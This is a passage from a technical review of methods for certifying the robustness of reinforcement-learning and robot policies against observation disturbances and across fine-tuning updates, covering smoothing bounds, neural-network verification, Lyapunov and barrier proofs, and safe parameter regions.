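4. The search raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible, and extends the tree.

On Freeway, the search certified a reward of at least 2 over 200 steps for the policy trained against worst-case disturbances, with ε = 1.2 at every step and σ = 0.75. Raising σ to 1.0 lowered the certified reward to 1. At ε = 1.5, the search certified a reward of 1 with σ = 1.5 and no reward with σ = 4.0. On Pong, it certified a non-zero reward only for small disturbances.

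These guarantees cover the worst case, but the search that produces them requires a deterministic environment that can be rewound, so it cannot be run on a physical robot. Each search also covers only one starting state. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, so Wu and colleagues cut pole balancing and motorway driving to 10 steps, and some searches still took four to five days.

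The confidence level is also a problem, because each state in the tree has a 5% chance of a wrong radius. Confidence in the whole tree is therefore 0.95^N, where N is the number of states the attacker could affect, and it falls below one half at N = 14. Wu and colleagues expect N to be small in practice, because real attackers can disturb only a few steps. Lowering the chance of error per state would also help, and cutting it from 5% to 0.001% only doubles the allowance for sampling error in each score, from 1.2% to 2.4% of the range of scores.

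A local-smoothing policy must also evaluate its network 10,000 times for each decision at run time. In these experiments, that took two to nine seconds per decision with networks far smaller than a VLA.

### A bound for the whole episode

Policy smoothing avoids this expense. The robot draws a single noise sample at each step, adds it to the observation and acts on the result. The attacker adds a disturbance ε_t at step t, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The only restriction is a budget B for the whole episode:

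√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … + ‖ε_T‖²) ≤ B.

Now choose any yes-or-no outcome of the episode, such as reaching the goal in time without touching a hazard. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the noisy policy achieves this outcome with probability at least p when nobody interferes, it does so under any such attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The proof replaces the attacker with simpler and simpler ones. A random attacker is never stronger than the best of the fixed rules it chooses among, so it is enough to consider fixed rules. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so in the worst possible environment only the combined length of the disturbances at the last two steps where the attacker acts matters. The attacker therefore does just as well by using all of that length at the earlier step. Repeating this argument from the end of the episode to the beginning leaves an attacker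 who uses the whole budget on one number in the first observation. This is the single-decision problem, whose solution is the formula above.

Suppose a policy succeeds in at least 95% of episodes under noise of σ = 0.2, and the disturbance over the whole episode has a total length of at most 0.2. Then the certified success rate is Φ(1.645 − 1), or about 74%. A disturbance of only 0.02 at each of 100 steps reaches this limit, because its total length is 0.02 × √100 = 0.2.

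| Total disturbance B | If equal over 100 steps | If equal over 1,000 steps | Certified success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0016 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0032 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0063 | 74% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.0095 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.0126 | 36% |

To certify 95% against a total disturbance of 0.2, the policy would have to succeed in 99.6% of noisy episodes.

With B = ε√H, this is the same calculation as CROP's global smoothing. Kumar and colleagues add a proof that it remains valid against an attacker who adapts. The proof makes no assumption about the policy's architecture or the environment and does not require a Markov decision process, so it also covers policies with memory. It does assume that the attacker alters each observation only once, when it arrives, and cannot change what the policy has stored.

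Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, using 10,000 episodes for each certificate at 95% confidence. The tasks were pole balancing (200 steps), a single point of Pong (about 100), Freeway (250) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (999), which has a continuous action. In Pong and pole balancing, the reward certified for the noisy policy under every possible attack was higher than the reward an undefended policy earned under one practical attack. The noisy policies also did much better than their certificates guaranteed when the team attacked them. The team could not tell whether the bound is pessimistic for these tasks or the attack was weak.

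The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has scored 21 points. The theorem must hold even in environments where one early disturbance ruins everything afterwards. In Pong, each point starts almost afresh, so an attacker needs a larger total budget to spoil a longer game, but the amount of noise that the policy can tolerate stays the same. A warehouse robot that makes a thousand separate picks in a shift poses a similar problem, so certifying each pick as its own episode would be far more useful than certifying the whole shift.

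### Average reward and aversion to risk

Kumar and colleagues can also bound the average reward, instead of a probability, by applying their theorem to a series of thresholds (the probability that the reward is above 1, above 2 and so on) and adding up the results. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average directly. It finds the lowest average reward among all distributions of episodes within a certain statistical distance of the undisturbed one, where the attacker's budget fixes the distance. This becomes a convex optimization problem with two unknowns. The team solved it using 1,000 noisy episodes, then used 10,000 new ones to obtain a bound with 99% confidence.

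Their certified averages for pole balancing and Freeway were higher than those of policy smoothing, especially for large disturbances on Freeway, but the difference shrank with more noise. The improvement can only come from how the two methods handle a finite sample. Kumar and colleagues' bound is exact for a one-step game in which the reward depends on a single noisy number, and the same game can be built to match every threshold at once, so with unlimited episodes no valid method that uses only the rewards could certify a higher average.

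ReCePS is more valuable for the other kinds of disturbance it covers. One version covers changes to the observations whose absolute values add up to no more than a set limit. Another covers attacks that replace a limited number of actions, provided that the policy itself sometimes picks a different action at random.

An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended this approach to a measure that penalizes them. If J is the total reward of an episode, the measure is

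(1/β) · ln E[exp(βJ)], with β below zero,

which is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance. With β = −0.6, a policy that scores 1 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the rest is worth 0.933. A policy that always scores 0.94 is worth 0.94 and comes out ahead, although its average is lower.

Li and colleagues trained policies with different degrees of risk aversion and computed certified values for each. They used σ = 0.05 for a simulated moon landing, 0.2 for pole balancing, and 0.5 for deciding when to repair a deteriorating machine. Risk-averse training generally raised the certified values, even when the test used the plain average. For the moon landing, the values rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

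The machine task suggests a reason. A cautious policy repairs the machine at a lower level of wear, so a misread sensor is less likely to make it delay an urgent repair. But an overly cautious policy wastes money on early repairs.

The benefit was greatest for large disturbances, where the certificates are weak. The moon-landing tests covered budgets up to 1, or twenty times the noise. At a budget of only 0.15, the policy-smoothing formula reduces a 95% success rate to a certified 9%. At larger budgets, the bound depends almost entirely on the lowest rewards the policy earns, which risk-averse training is designed to raise.

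Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker disturbs only the first observation. For Gaussian noise and the two measures of size they test, Kumar and colleagues' theorem largely removes this restriction, because using the whole budget on the first observation is already the worst case the bound must allow for.

### What the noise costs

All these certificates apply only to the policy with noise added. If a developer certifies that version but deploys the original because it works better, the deployed policy is uncertified.

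Ahmed's experiment shows how large the difference can be. Four simulated robots had to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid, each seeing only the 5-by-5 area around it. Ahmed trained their shared policy in several ways and measured the fraction of robots that arrived, first with clean observations and then under 21 attack settings. The two success columns below are for the unsmoothed policies, while the radius applies only to the smoothed versions.

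| Training | Clean success | Success under the worst attack | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Training against attacks | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| The same, then further practice with a reward for stability under noise | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| The same, then training for a larger radius on recorded episodes | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

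Smoothing any of these policies with σ = 0.10 lowered clean success to about 65%. Ahmed therefore recommends deploying the unsmoothed policy and treats the radius only as an indicator of how stable training has made that policy.

The last row shows that fine-tuning for a certificate can make a policy worse. Further training for a larger radius reduced the starting policy's clean success from 96.7% to 57.5%, and the retrained policy performed worst of all the policies under attack despite having the best certificate. Ahmed attributes the drop in clean success to the retrained policy reaching states that were missing from the recorded episodes. Its average radius of 0.207 was close to the test's maximum of 0.22, so in most states it picked the same action almost regardless of the noise.

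This does not contradict the certificate, because the attacks were much larger than the disturbances it covered. They could change each of the 75 numbers in an observation by 0.2 or more, which allows a total length of at least 1.7. Even a false obstacle in a single cell, which turns a 0 into a 1, has length 1.

How much the noise lowers a policy's success rate depends on the task and the training. Kumar and colleagues also add noise during training, so that the policy learns to work with it. A lower success rate under noise also weakens the certificate. For example, a policy that succeeds in 65% of its noisy episodes has a certified success rate of only 27% against a total disturbance equal to σ.

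### Moved cameras, changed objects and larger robots

A limit on the length of a disturbance suits faint noise and subtle tampering, but not most of the ways a kitchen changes. Suppose somebody puts a mug on the table, and in the camera image the mug covers 10 by 10 pixels and differs from the table by half the brightness range. In a single frame, this change has length 0.5 × √100 = 5, which is 25 times the budget of 0.2 for the whole episode in the earlier example. To certify 74% success against that one frame, the noise level σ would have to be 5, or five times the difference between black and white. Moving the camera usually causes an even larger change, because it alters the brightness along every edge in the image.

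The theorems also fix everything except the observations. A heavier load, a weak motor or a slippery floor changes the dynamics, and a smoothing certificate does not cover it. (Corrupted training data call for a different kind of certificate.)

The evidence comes from simulated games and small control tasks. Each observation consists of two numbers in the hill-climbing car task and four in the cart-and-pole task. Kumar and colleagues' games use greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. None of these five works tests a VLA or a physical robot.

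The policy-smoothing theorem can apply to a VLA, and executing actions in chunks would help. If each chunk contains 50 actions, a 500-step episode involves only ten observations. A total disturbance of 0.2 then allows 0.063 per observation, compared with 0.009 if the policy took a new observation at every step. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Spread evenly over them, a disturbance of 0.063 changes each by about a twenty-fourth of the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record. An attacker could concentrate the disturbance on a few pixels, but the allowance is small either way. In practice, the guarantee for a VLA would depend on how much noise it can tolerate in its camera images while still doing its job, since that determines both p and σ.

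### After fine-tuning

The policy-smoothing theorem holds for every policy, including the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning does invalidate the measured p, as it would any result counted from test episodes. The owner can keep the formula, the noise level and the budget, but has to sample another 10,000 episodes. That takes a little over an hour of computing when each episode is one point of Pong, and would take 500 hours on a physical robot with three-minute episodes.

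Clean tests cannot replace tests under noise. Suppose an update raises clean success from 95% to 98% but lowers success under noise from 95% to 80%, because the new demonstrations contained no noise. With B equal to σ, the certified success rate falls from 74% to 44%, but an owner who tests only in clean conditions sees an improvement.

CROP's reward certificates also have to be recomputed after fine-tuning. The new policy scores actions differently and visits different states, so the sampled episodes and the search tree are out of date. The radius for a single action is an exception because the robot can compute it during operation from its current parameters, though this takes thousands of network evaluations per decision. The radius guarantees only that a small disturbance would not have changed the action, so a badly fine-tuned robot can have a large radius for a wrong action.

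An advance guarantee would need a lower limit on p that holds for every permitted update. If a manufacturer could prove that the success rate under noise stays at or above 90% after any permitted update, the theorem would give a certified rate of at least 61% for every version when B equals σ. Smoothing cannot provide that lower limit because it limits only the effect of changing the observations, not the effect of changing the parameters.

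## Proofs about the network and its control loop, and checking them again after an update

Deductive proofs use the network's weights instead of samples of its behaviour, and researchers have produced them for small controllers in simulated physics. A proof does not apply to updated weights, but the owner may be able to reuse much of the work behind it.

### Bounding the outputs of a network

A verifier is a program that computes limits on a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, passes a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, illustrate it with a network small enough to check by hand. Their numbers match

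y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−2x),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. The input x can lie anywhere from −5 to 3, and the specification requires y to stay between −2 and 12.

1. The neuron ReLU(x) receives a number between −5 and 3, so its output lies between 0 and 3.
2. The neuron ReLU(−2x) receives a number between −6 and 10, so its output lies between 0 and 10.
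3. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 13.

This bound is sound, but it does not prove the specification, because 13 is more than 12. The true maximum is 10, at x = −5. To reach 13, x would have to be 3 for one neuron and −5 for the other, and the intervals do not encode that both neurons receive the same x.

Splitting the input set in two solves the problem. For x between −5 and −1, the same steps give a y between 2 and 10. For x between −1 and 3, they give a y between 0 and 5. Both output ranges meet the specification, and the two input intervals together cover every input.

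A tighter technique, CROWN, doesn't need the split here because it expresses each limit as a line in x. Over this input range, ReLU(x) never exceeds 0.375x + 1.875, and ReLU(−2x) never exceeds −1.25x + 3.75. So y never exceeds −0.875x + 5.625, whose maximum over the range is exactly 10.

Branch and bound automates the splitting. If the verifier can neither prove the property from the bounds nor find an input that violates it, it divides the problem in two and tries each half. When the network has many inputs, the verifier usually splits on a neuron, which is active in one branch and outputs zero in the other. Once every neuron is fixed, the network is linear and the bounds are exact, so the search always ends in a proof or a counterexample, given enough time.

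A proof can take a very long time, because n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ cases. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, a good choice of splits avoids most of the cases. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, report that one slow proof, for a classifier with 512 neurons, had a search tree of only 345 nodes.

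### Following the robot through an episode

The verifier checks a closed loop one step at a time, starting from a set of initial states. At each step, it bounds the actions the policy may take from any state in the current set, then uses the equations of motion to bound the states that can follow. These sets of possible states are called reachable sets. If none of them touches a hazard and the last one lies inside the goal, the policy reaches the goal safely from every initial state.

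*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) works through a two-step case. The state starts at 1, the policy's action equals the observed state, and the next state is the old state plus the action. Each observation may be wrong by up to 0.5. The sets below leave out random noise in the motion, which averages to zero.

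| Step | State | Observation and action | Reward (state + action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

The total reward is therefore between 4 and 8, compared with 6 when the observations are correct. The lower limit is exact in this case because observations that are 0.5 too low at both steps produce a total reward of 4.

The computed sets are usually too large, and the excess grows with each step. Suppose a robot is at position s relative to its target and takes the action −0.5s, so that every step halves the distance. If s starts between −1 and 1, the action lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Plain interval arithmetic adds these two ranges as if they were unrelated and puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5, although it actually lies between −0.5 and 0.5. After ten steps the robot is within 0.001 of its target, but the computed set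 runs from −57.7 to 57.7.

Better tools track how the action depends on the state, which slows this growth but does not always stop it. They still need the rule that the next state is s + a, or its equivalent for a real machine, to compute the consequences of the robot's actions.

### The largest systems verified

Two annual competitions show what current tools can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the one for networks on their own, where eight teams attempted 25 sets of problems. The closed-loop competition is more relevant to robots. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, tested five tools on 12 simulated systems, each with a small neural controller and known equations of motion. The table shows some results for CORA, one of the five tools.

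| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaching a height | 12 | 192 | 50 | proved in 30 s |
| Car-like robot reaching a goal | 4 | 500 | 50 | proved in 8 s |
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 100 | 50 | proved in 3 s |
| Navigation round an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 30 | proved in 423 s |
| The same, training on sets of states | 4 | 128 | 30 | proved in 2 s |
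| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | undecided after 100 s |

The docking controller looked stable in simulation, but its computed reachable set "explodes over time". For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA completed the proof only after the team cut the range of each starting variable to 40% of its original size. Even the quadrotor's proof applies only if the drone starts perfectly level and without rotation, and has a mass of exactly 1.4. Its starting position and velocity may vary by 0.4 in each direction.

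The result can also depend on how a tool models the control loop. The tool immrax models the controller as updating its command continuously, whereas the other tools model it as holding each command until the next decision. This difference led to conflicting results on two of the 12 systems.

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but one took more than 200 times as long to verify. The other was trained on whole sets of states at once, which made its behaviour easier to bound. Ordinary fine-tuning does not optimize for this, so it could presumably turn a policy that takes two seconds to verify into one that takes minutes or that the tool cannot verify at all, even if the policy remains safe.

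The 2026 competition again covered 12 systems, this time with four tools (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). All of these controllers are tiny compared with a VLA. The quadrotor's controller, which has 12 inputs and three outputs, has about 9,300 parameters, and a VLA with three billion parameters has more than 300,000 times as many. A VLA also takes camera images as input, so a closed-loop proof would need equations for what the camera sees from every position the robot might reach.

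### Proofs that do not depend on the horizon

A Lyapunov function can show that a robot settles at its target without following it step by step. The function assigns each state a number V, similar to stored energy, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls whenever the robot moves. If the robot moves in discrete steps, the drop must also not become negligible while the robot is still away from the target. A robot that meets these conditions settles at the target. For the robot that halves its distance at each step, V = s² works because each step reduces V to a quarter. This proof covers an episode of any length, whereas the interval calculation was useless after ten steps.

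Finding V is harder for a real controller, so developers often train a second neural network to serve as V and penalize violations at sampled states. Meeting the conditions at those samples does not guarantee them everywhere in between, as *Hyperlyve* (2026) points out, so a verifier has to check the whole region. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up this check by running branch and bound on graphics processors and using tighter bounds. The method allows for outside disturbances and was tested on six simulated systems.

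But the amount of computation still grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten pieces gives 10,000 boxes for a system with four variables and a trillion for one with twelve.

A barrier function plays a similar role for safety. It is non-negative wherever the robot may start and negative in every hazard. If the policy can never take the robot from a non-negative value to a negative one, the robot never reaches a hazard.

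Take a robot that approaches a wall at speed v, from a distance d, with brakes that can slow it by at most b. A natural barrier function is

B = d − v²/(2b),

the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At 2 metres per second with b = 4, stopping takes half a metre. When B reaches zero, the robot has to brake as hard as it can, so the verifier must show that the network commands full braking at every such state. A fine-tuned policy that brakes at 3.5 there fails the check. A heavy load that reduces b to 3.2 lengthens the stop to 0.625 metres, and the old proof no longer applies even though nobody has changed the policy. (Engineers also use barrier functions in safety filters, which override the policy instead of proving something about it.)

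Fine-tuning affects only part of such a proof. The values of V do not depend on the policy, so the owner needs to recheck only that V still falls under the new policy. In the example, V = s² falls for every policy a = −ks with k between 0 and 2, so the same V works for any update that keeps k in that range. If the check fails, the updated policy may still be stable, but proving it would require a different V.

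### Training for a proof with a learned model

CAROL, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, is for robots whose equations of motion nobody has written down. It trains the policy and a model of the dynamics together:

1. The robot acts, and the recorded data train a network to predict the next state and the reward.
2. A verifier follows the policy through several steps of this learned model, allowing for every permitted observation error, and computes a lower limit on the reward.
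3. Training adjusts the policy to earn more reward and to narrow the gap between the ordinary reward and this lower limit.

The learned model is never exact, so the verifier widens each predicted state by a measured error limit. In the experiments, this limit held with probability 0.9 for each prediction. The theorem then guarantees that the true worst-case reward is at least the computed value, minus an allowance for sampling, minus

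(1 − 0.9^T) · C,

where T is the number of steps and C is a constant. The bracket is 0.65 for 10 steps and 0.88 for 20, so most of C has to come off the bound within a very short episode. The certified values that Yang and colleagues plot are the computed ones, before either deduction.

CAROL was tested on four simulated walking robots. Training allowed for observation errors of 0.05 or 0.075, depending on the robot, but the certificates cover errors of only 1/255, or about 0.004. Even for errors this small, the method could not give a good certificate for the four-legged Ant once the horizon reached 10 steps, or for HalfCheetah at 20. Episodes for these robots normally last up to 1,000 steps.

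CAROL's policies performed much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Adding errors of up to 0.05 to Ant's observations cut the ordinary policy's reward from 4,052 to 406, but CAROL's only from 5,697 to 5,362. On another robot, Walker2d, a robust training method without episode-level proofs scored higher than CAROL both with and without the attack.

After fine-tuning, the owner of such a robot would have to recheck the model as well as the policy, because the new policy may visit states where the model's predictions are worse. Some evidence suggests that a certificate does not depend heavily on the particular model. When Yang and colleagues certified their policies with five separately trained models, the results were only slightly worse.

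### Reusing a proof after an update

The verifier can always be run again from scratch, but several methods shorten the second run. IVAN, a tool by Ugare and colleagues, keeps the search tree from the first proof. In their worked example, the tree has nine nodes: four where the bounds were too loose and the verifier had to split, and five leaves where the bounds were tight enough. IVAN starts the second proof at the leaves, skipping the four failed attempts. It also drops splits that barely improved the bounds, which leaves only three bounds to compute in the example. IVAN computes these from the new weights, so the second proof is as sound as one from scratch.

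Starting from an unchanged tree saves at most about half the bound computations, because such a tree has almost as many splits as leaves. Dropping the poor splits saves more. In the best case, IVAN took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5, after cutting the tree from 345 nodes to 28.

Reusing conclusions is riskier than reusing splits. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store combinations of neuron states that the verifier has found impossible and reuse them in later questions about the same network, which makes verification up to 1.9 times as fast. But an update to the network can make those combinations possible. In the two-neuron network, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−2x) can never both be positive. If training changes the second to ReLU(−2x + 1), both are positive for every x between 0 and 0.5, and a verifier that still ruled out that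 combination could certify something false.

In *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023) avoid this by testing old conclusions before reusing them. Their tool, DeepInc, writes the network, the permitted inputs and a violation of the property as one system of constraints. If no values satisfy all the constraints, the property holds. The first proof divides the search for such values into branches and finds a contradiction in each. After an update, DeepInc recalculates the limits on each variable and checks whether the contradictions remain. If one has disappeared, it searches that branch again.

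Wei and Liu try to avoid computing new bounds at all. They replace each weight with a small interval and verify the resulting "interval network" once. The result holds as long as training keeps every weight inside its interval. In the two-neuron example, if the weight −2 can vary between −2.1 and −1.9, the output stays between 1.9 and 10.5 on one half of the input set and between 0 and 5.1 on the other, so the specification still holds. Training that moves the weight to −2.1 therefore needs no new proof. If training moves it to −2.5, the output can reach 12.5, which violates the specification.

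If only the last layer changes, the verifier can also keep its bounds for all the earlier layers. The table compares the time for a new proof with the time for an updated one.

| Method | Network | Change to the weights | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVAN | image classifiers, 512 to 9,508 neurons | rounding to 16 or 8 bits | 2.4 times on average |
| IVAN | aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons | rounding to 16 or 8 bits | 3.8 times on average |
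| DeepInc | aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons | random, up to 5% per weight | 2.0 times in total |
| Wei and Liu | human motion prediction, 100 neurons per hidden layer | one training step, all layers | 27 times (11.6 s to 0.43 s) |
| Wei and Liu | the same | one training step, last layer only | 94 times (11.4 s to 0.12 s) |

The figures in the last two rows measure how quickly Wei and Liu's verifier recovers most of an incomplete proof. It established the property for only about 93% of the input set after the updates, and for about 94% even when it started from scratch.

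*Sparse Transfer Learning Accelerates and Enhances Certified Robustness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies reuse to randomized smoothing, which gives statistical certificates. The researchers adapted an image network, ResNet-50, to a new task by changing only some of its parameters, and reused stored results from the original network's runs on noisy images. Changing 1% of the parameters cut certification time by 78% to 92%, depending on which parameters could change. But only 53% to 55% of the test images were both correctly classified and certified, compared with 61% when all the parameters could change.

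The method also requires the old and new tasks to use the same inputs. An updated robot would rarely meet this condition, because its camera images change with its surroundings and its actions.

### Why the savings shrink

Li and colleagues reduced the time by 1% to 16% when 64% of the parameters had changed. IVAN also loses its advantage as the changes get larger. Ugare and colleagues tested it by randomly changing every weight in five image classifiers. With changes of 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as a new proof. With changes of 10%, it was slower than a new proof for four of the five networks, and in the worst case took nearly twice as long.

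The old splits were useful because they separated the cases that mattered for the old network. After a large update, different neurons are active for a given input, so the bounds on many of the old leaves are no longer tight enough. The verifier has to split those leaves further, on top of old splits that no longer help. With interval networks, wider intervals cover larger updates but loosen the bounds, and if they are too wide, the verifier can't prove the property even for the original weights.

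DeepInc did better, with between 86% and 89% of the old contradictions still usable whether the weights changed by 0.1% or by 5%. Every property had the same result before and after the change. But these changes were random, so they partly cancelled out. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and each weight changes by 0.01. The neuron's weighted sum typically moves by about 0.1 if the signs are random, but by 1 if training pushes all the weights in the same direction. None of the deductive experiments adapted a network to a new task, when such coordinated changes are most likely.

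### A fast check is still a check

However fast the verifier is, it could reject the updated policy. Wei and Liu accept that the system must then stop and somebody must repair the network. So before release, a manufacturer relying on re-verification can promise only that an uncertified version will not run, not that the robot will remain certified. Even that promise requires whoever performs the update to have the weights, the specification, a model of the dynamics and a verifier. With a closed fine-tuning service, the company that runs it would have to do the check.

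Reusing a proof also requires a first proof, and nobody has one for a VLA in closed loop. A 94-fold speed-up is small compared with the 300,000-fold difference in size, especially as the computation needed can grow much faster than the number of parameters. The re-verification experiments also tested networks on their own, not in a control loop. In a closed loop, the policy acts from the first step, so changing it can alter every later reachable set. Lyapunov and barrier conditions are better suited to reuse because each applies to a single step.

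Two results in this work do hold in advance, within narrow limits. An interval network covers every update that stays inside its intervals, which makes them a small safe parameter region. Wei and Liu set the intervals at five times the largest change in a single training step, so they could run out after a few steps. Ugare and colleagues prove a similar result for changes to the last layer. Leaving aside a factor for how the property is written, the existing proof tree remains valid if the length of the weight change is at most

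(smallest proved margin) / (greatest length of the last layer's input).

The two-weight policy has only one layer, so the formula applies to it directly. For disturbances of length up to 0.1, the margin is at least 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the input's length is at most 1.22. The manufacturer can therefore guarantee robustness to these disturbances for every weight change of length up to 0.41. The earlier update from (3, 4) to (2.6, 4.4) has length 0.57, which exceeds this limit, and it reduced the certified radius to 0.078. For a deep network, the result covers only updates that leave every earlier layer unchanged, which excludes most of the ways owners fine-tune a VLA.

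## Regions of parameters in which every policy is safe

Fine-tuning could move a policy's parameters outside Wei and Liu's intervals after a few training steps. If a manufacturer could compute a much larger safe region around the released policy's parameters, and the owner's training software kept the parameters inside it, the certificate would remain valid after fine-tuning, even on data collected after the manufacturer issued it. Research on such regions began with image classifiers and extended to policies for small grid worlds in 2026.

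### Bounding outputs over weights

To prove robustness to disturbances, a verifier fixes the weights and lets the input vary. To find a safe parameter region, it fixes the input and lets each weight vary within an interval, and interval bound propagation limits the outputs in much the same way. On the input (1, −0.5), the two-weight policy with weights (3, 4) picks A with a margin of 1. If the first weight can move by up to α₁ and the second by up to α₂, the smallest possible sum is

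1 − α₁ − 0.5α₂.

As long as this is positive, every policy in the box of weights picks A.

Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, looked for the largest ε by which every weight in a layer can change without affecting how a classifier labels a given image. Their method computes a lower bound on the score of the correct class and an upper bound on the score of every other class, then searches for the largest ε at which the lower bound still exceeds all the upper bounds. They had in mind both the rounding of weights to save memory and an attack that alters one layer's weights so that the network misclassifies chosen images but still classifies most others correctly. The table shows their results for a ten-layer network that classifies handwritten digits.

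| Layer changed | Certified change per weight | Largest change made by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |

The attack had to change the last layer by about nine times the certified amount, and layer 7 by 21,000 times. Since the size of the attack hardly depended on the layer, the certified values probably fall mostly because the bounds are looser, not because the network is less stable. Weng and colleagues also point out that their bounds loosen with every further layer they pass through.

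### Boxes inside boxes

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, turned such bounds into a training method called InterContiNet. One of their examples is a car that learns to drive in winter and must not forget how to handle snow while it learns in summer. The method trains a network on several tasks in turn:

1. It trains the weights on the first task in the ordinary way.
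2. It puts a wide interval around each weight, then narrows the intervals until the worst accuracy anywhere in the box, as computed by interval arithmetic, reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy.
3. It trains the next task with every weight confined to its interval, and computes a new box inside the old one.

Each box lies inside all the earlier ones, so later training cannot invalidate an earlier guarantee. In one run on pictures of clothing, the network had 95.3% accuracy on the first task and the guarantee was set to preserve 95% of that, so later training could not lower the accuracy below about 90.5%. Boxes also make the computation manageable, because intersecting two of them only requires comparing their edges. The sets of weights that work well for a task have irregular shapes, and finding where several of them overlap is NP-hard in general.

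The usual test is Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. The table gives the average accuracy over all five tasks after training on the last one. Elastic weight consolidation, a common remedy for forgetting, penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks but sets no hard limit on those changes.

| What the network must do | Plain training | Elastic weight consolidation | InterContiNet | Training on all tasks at once |
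|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two digits, knowing the pair | 96.3% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Say which member of a pair it sees, not knowing the pair | 64.6% | 76.9% | 77.8% | 99.0% |
| Name any of the ten digits | 19.0% | 18.9% | 40.7% | 98.5% |

InterContiNet performed about as well as elastic weight consolidation and also provided a guarantee, but it misclassified most digits in the hardest setting. On photographs, in the easiest setting, its accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 93.0% for a method without guarantees that trains the network to keep its old outputs instead of its old weights.

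The method cannot handle batch normalization, a common component that rescales a layer's outputs using running averages, because nobody can bound those averages in advance. Wołczyk and colleagues also acknowledge that they compute the guarantee on the training images, so it may not hold for new ones.

### The largest safe box

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, separate the region from the training. Let φ be a score for which lower is better, such as the error rate on the original task, and let M be any procedure that takes the parameters θ and a new dataset D′ and returns a change to θ. They call M a δ-safe update mechanism if

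for every dataset D′, the expected value of φ at θ + M(θ, D′) is at most δ.

The definition covers every dataset, including carelessly or maliciously assembled ones, so it guarantees nothing about performance on the new task. It also covers the empty dataset, so the original model must already meet the limit. If it does, a procedure that never changes the model is safe under this definition.

A locally invariant domain is a connected set T of parameters that contains θ and in which every θ′ has an expected φ of at most δ. Any training procedure becomes a safe update mechanism if its result always lies in T. The set {θ} qualifies but allows no learning, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a domain that is as large as possible. Searching over sets of every shape is intractable, so they restrict the search to boxes and replace the true worst case with the bound from interval arithmetic.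 The resulting box is safe on the examples used, but may be smaller than necessary.

For the two-weight policy, the problem can be solved by hand. The area of the box is 4α₁α₂, and maximizing it is the same as maximizing ln α₁ + ln α₂. The limit is α₁ + 0.5α₂ ≤ 1. A multiplier λ puts a price on exceeding it:

L = ln α₁ + ln α₂ + λ(1 − α₁ − 0.5α₂).

For a given λ, the best widths are α₁ = 1/λ and α₂ = 2/λ. They use up the limit exactly when λ = 2, which gives α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 1. The first weight can therefore range from 2.5 to 3.5 and the second from 3 to 5. The second has more room because its input is smaller. (On the edge of the box the sum can reach zero, so a certificate would need slightly narrower intervals.)

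When there are millions of weights, a primal-dual method approaches the solution in small steps. Each step widens the intervals in the direction that raises L, and raises λ if the bound breaks the limit or lowers it otherwise. This is repeated a few hundred times. Because accuracy changes in jumps, the search uses a smooth substitute, the average probability given to the correct answer. A separate check at the end computes the guaranteed accuracy over the box.

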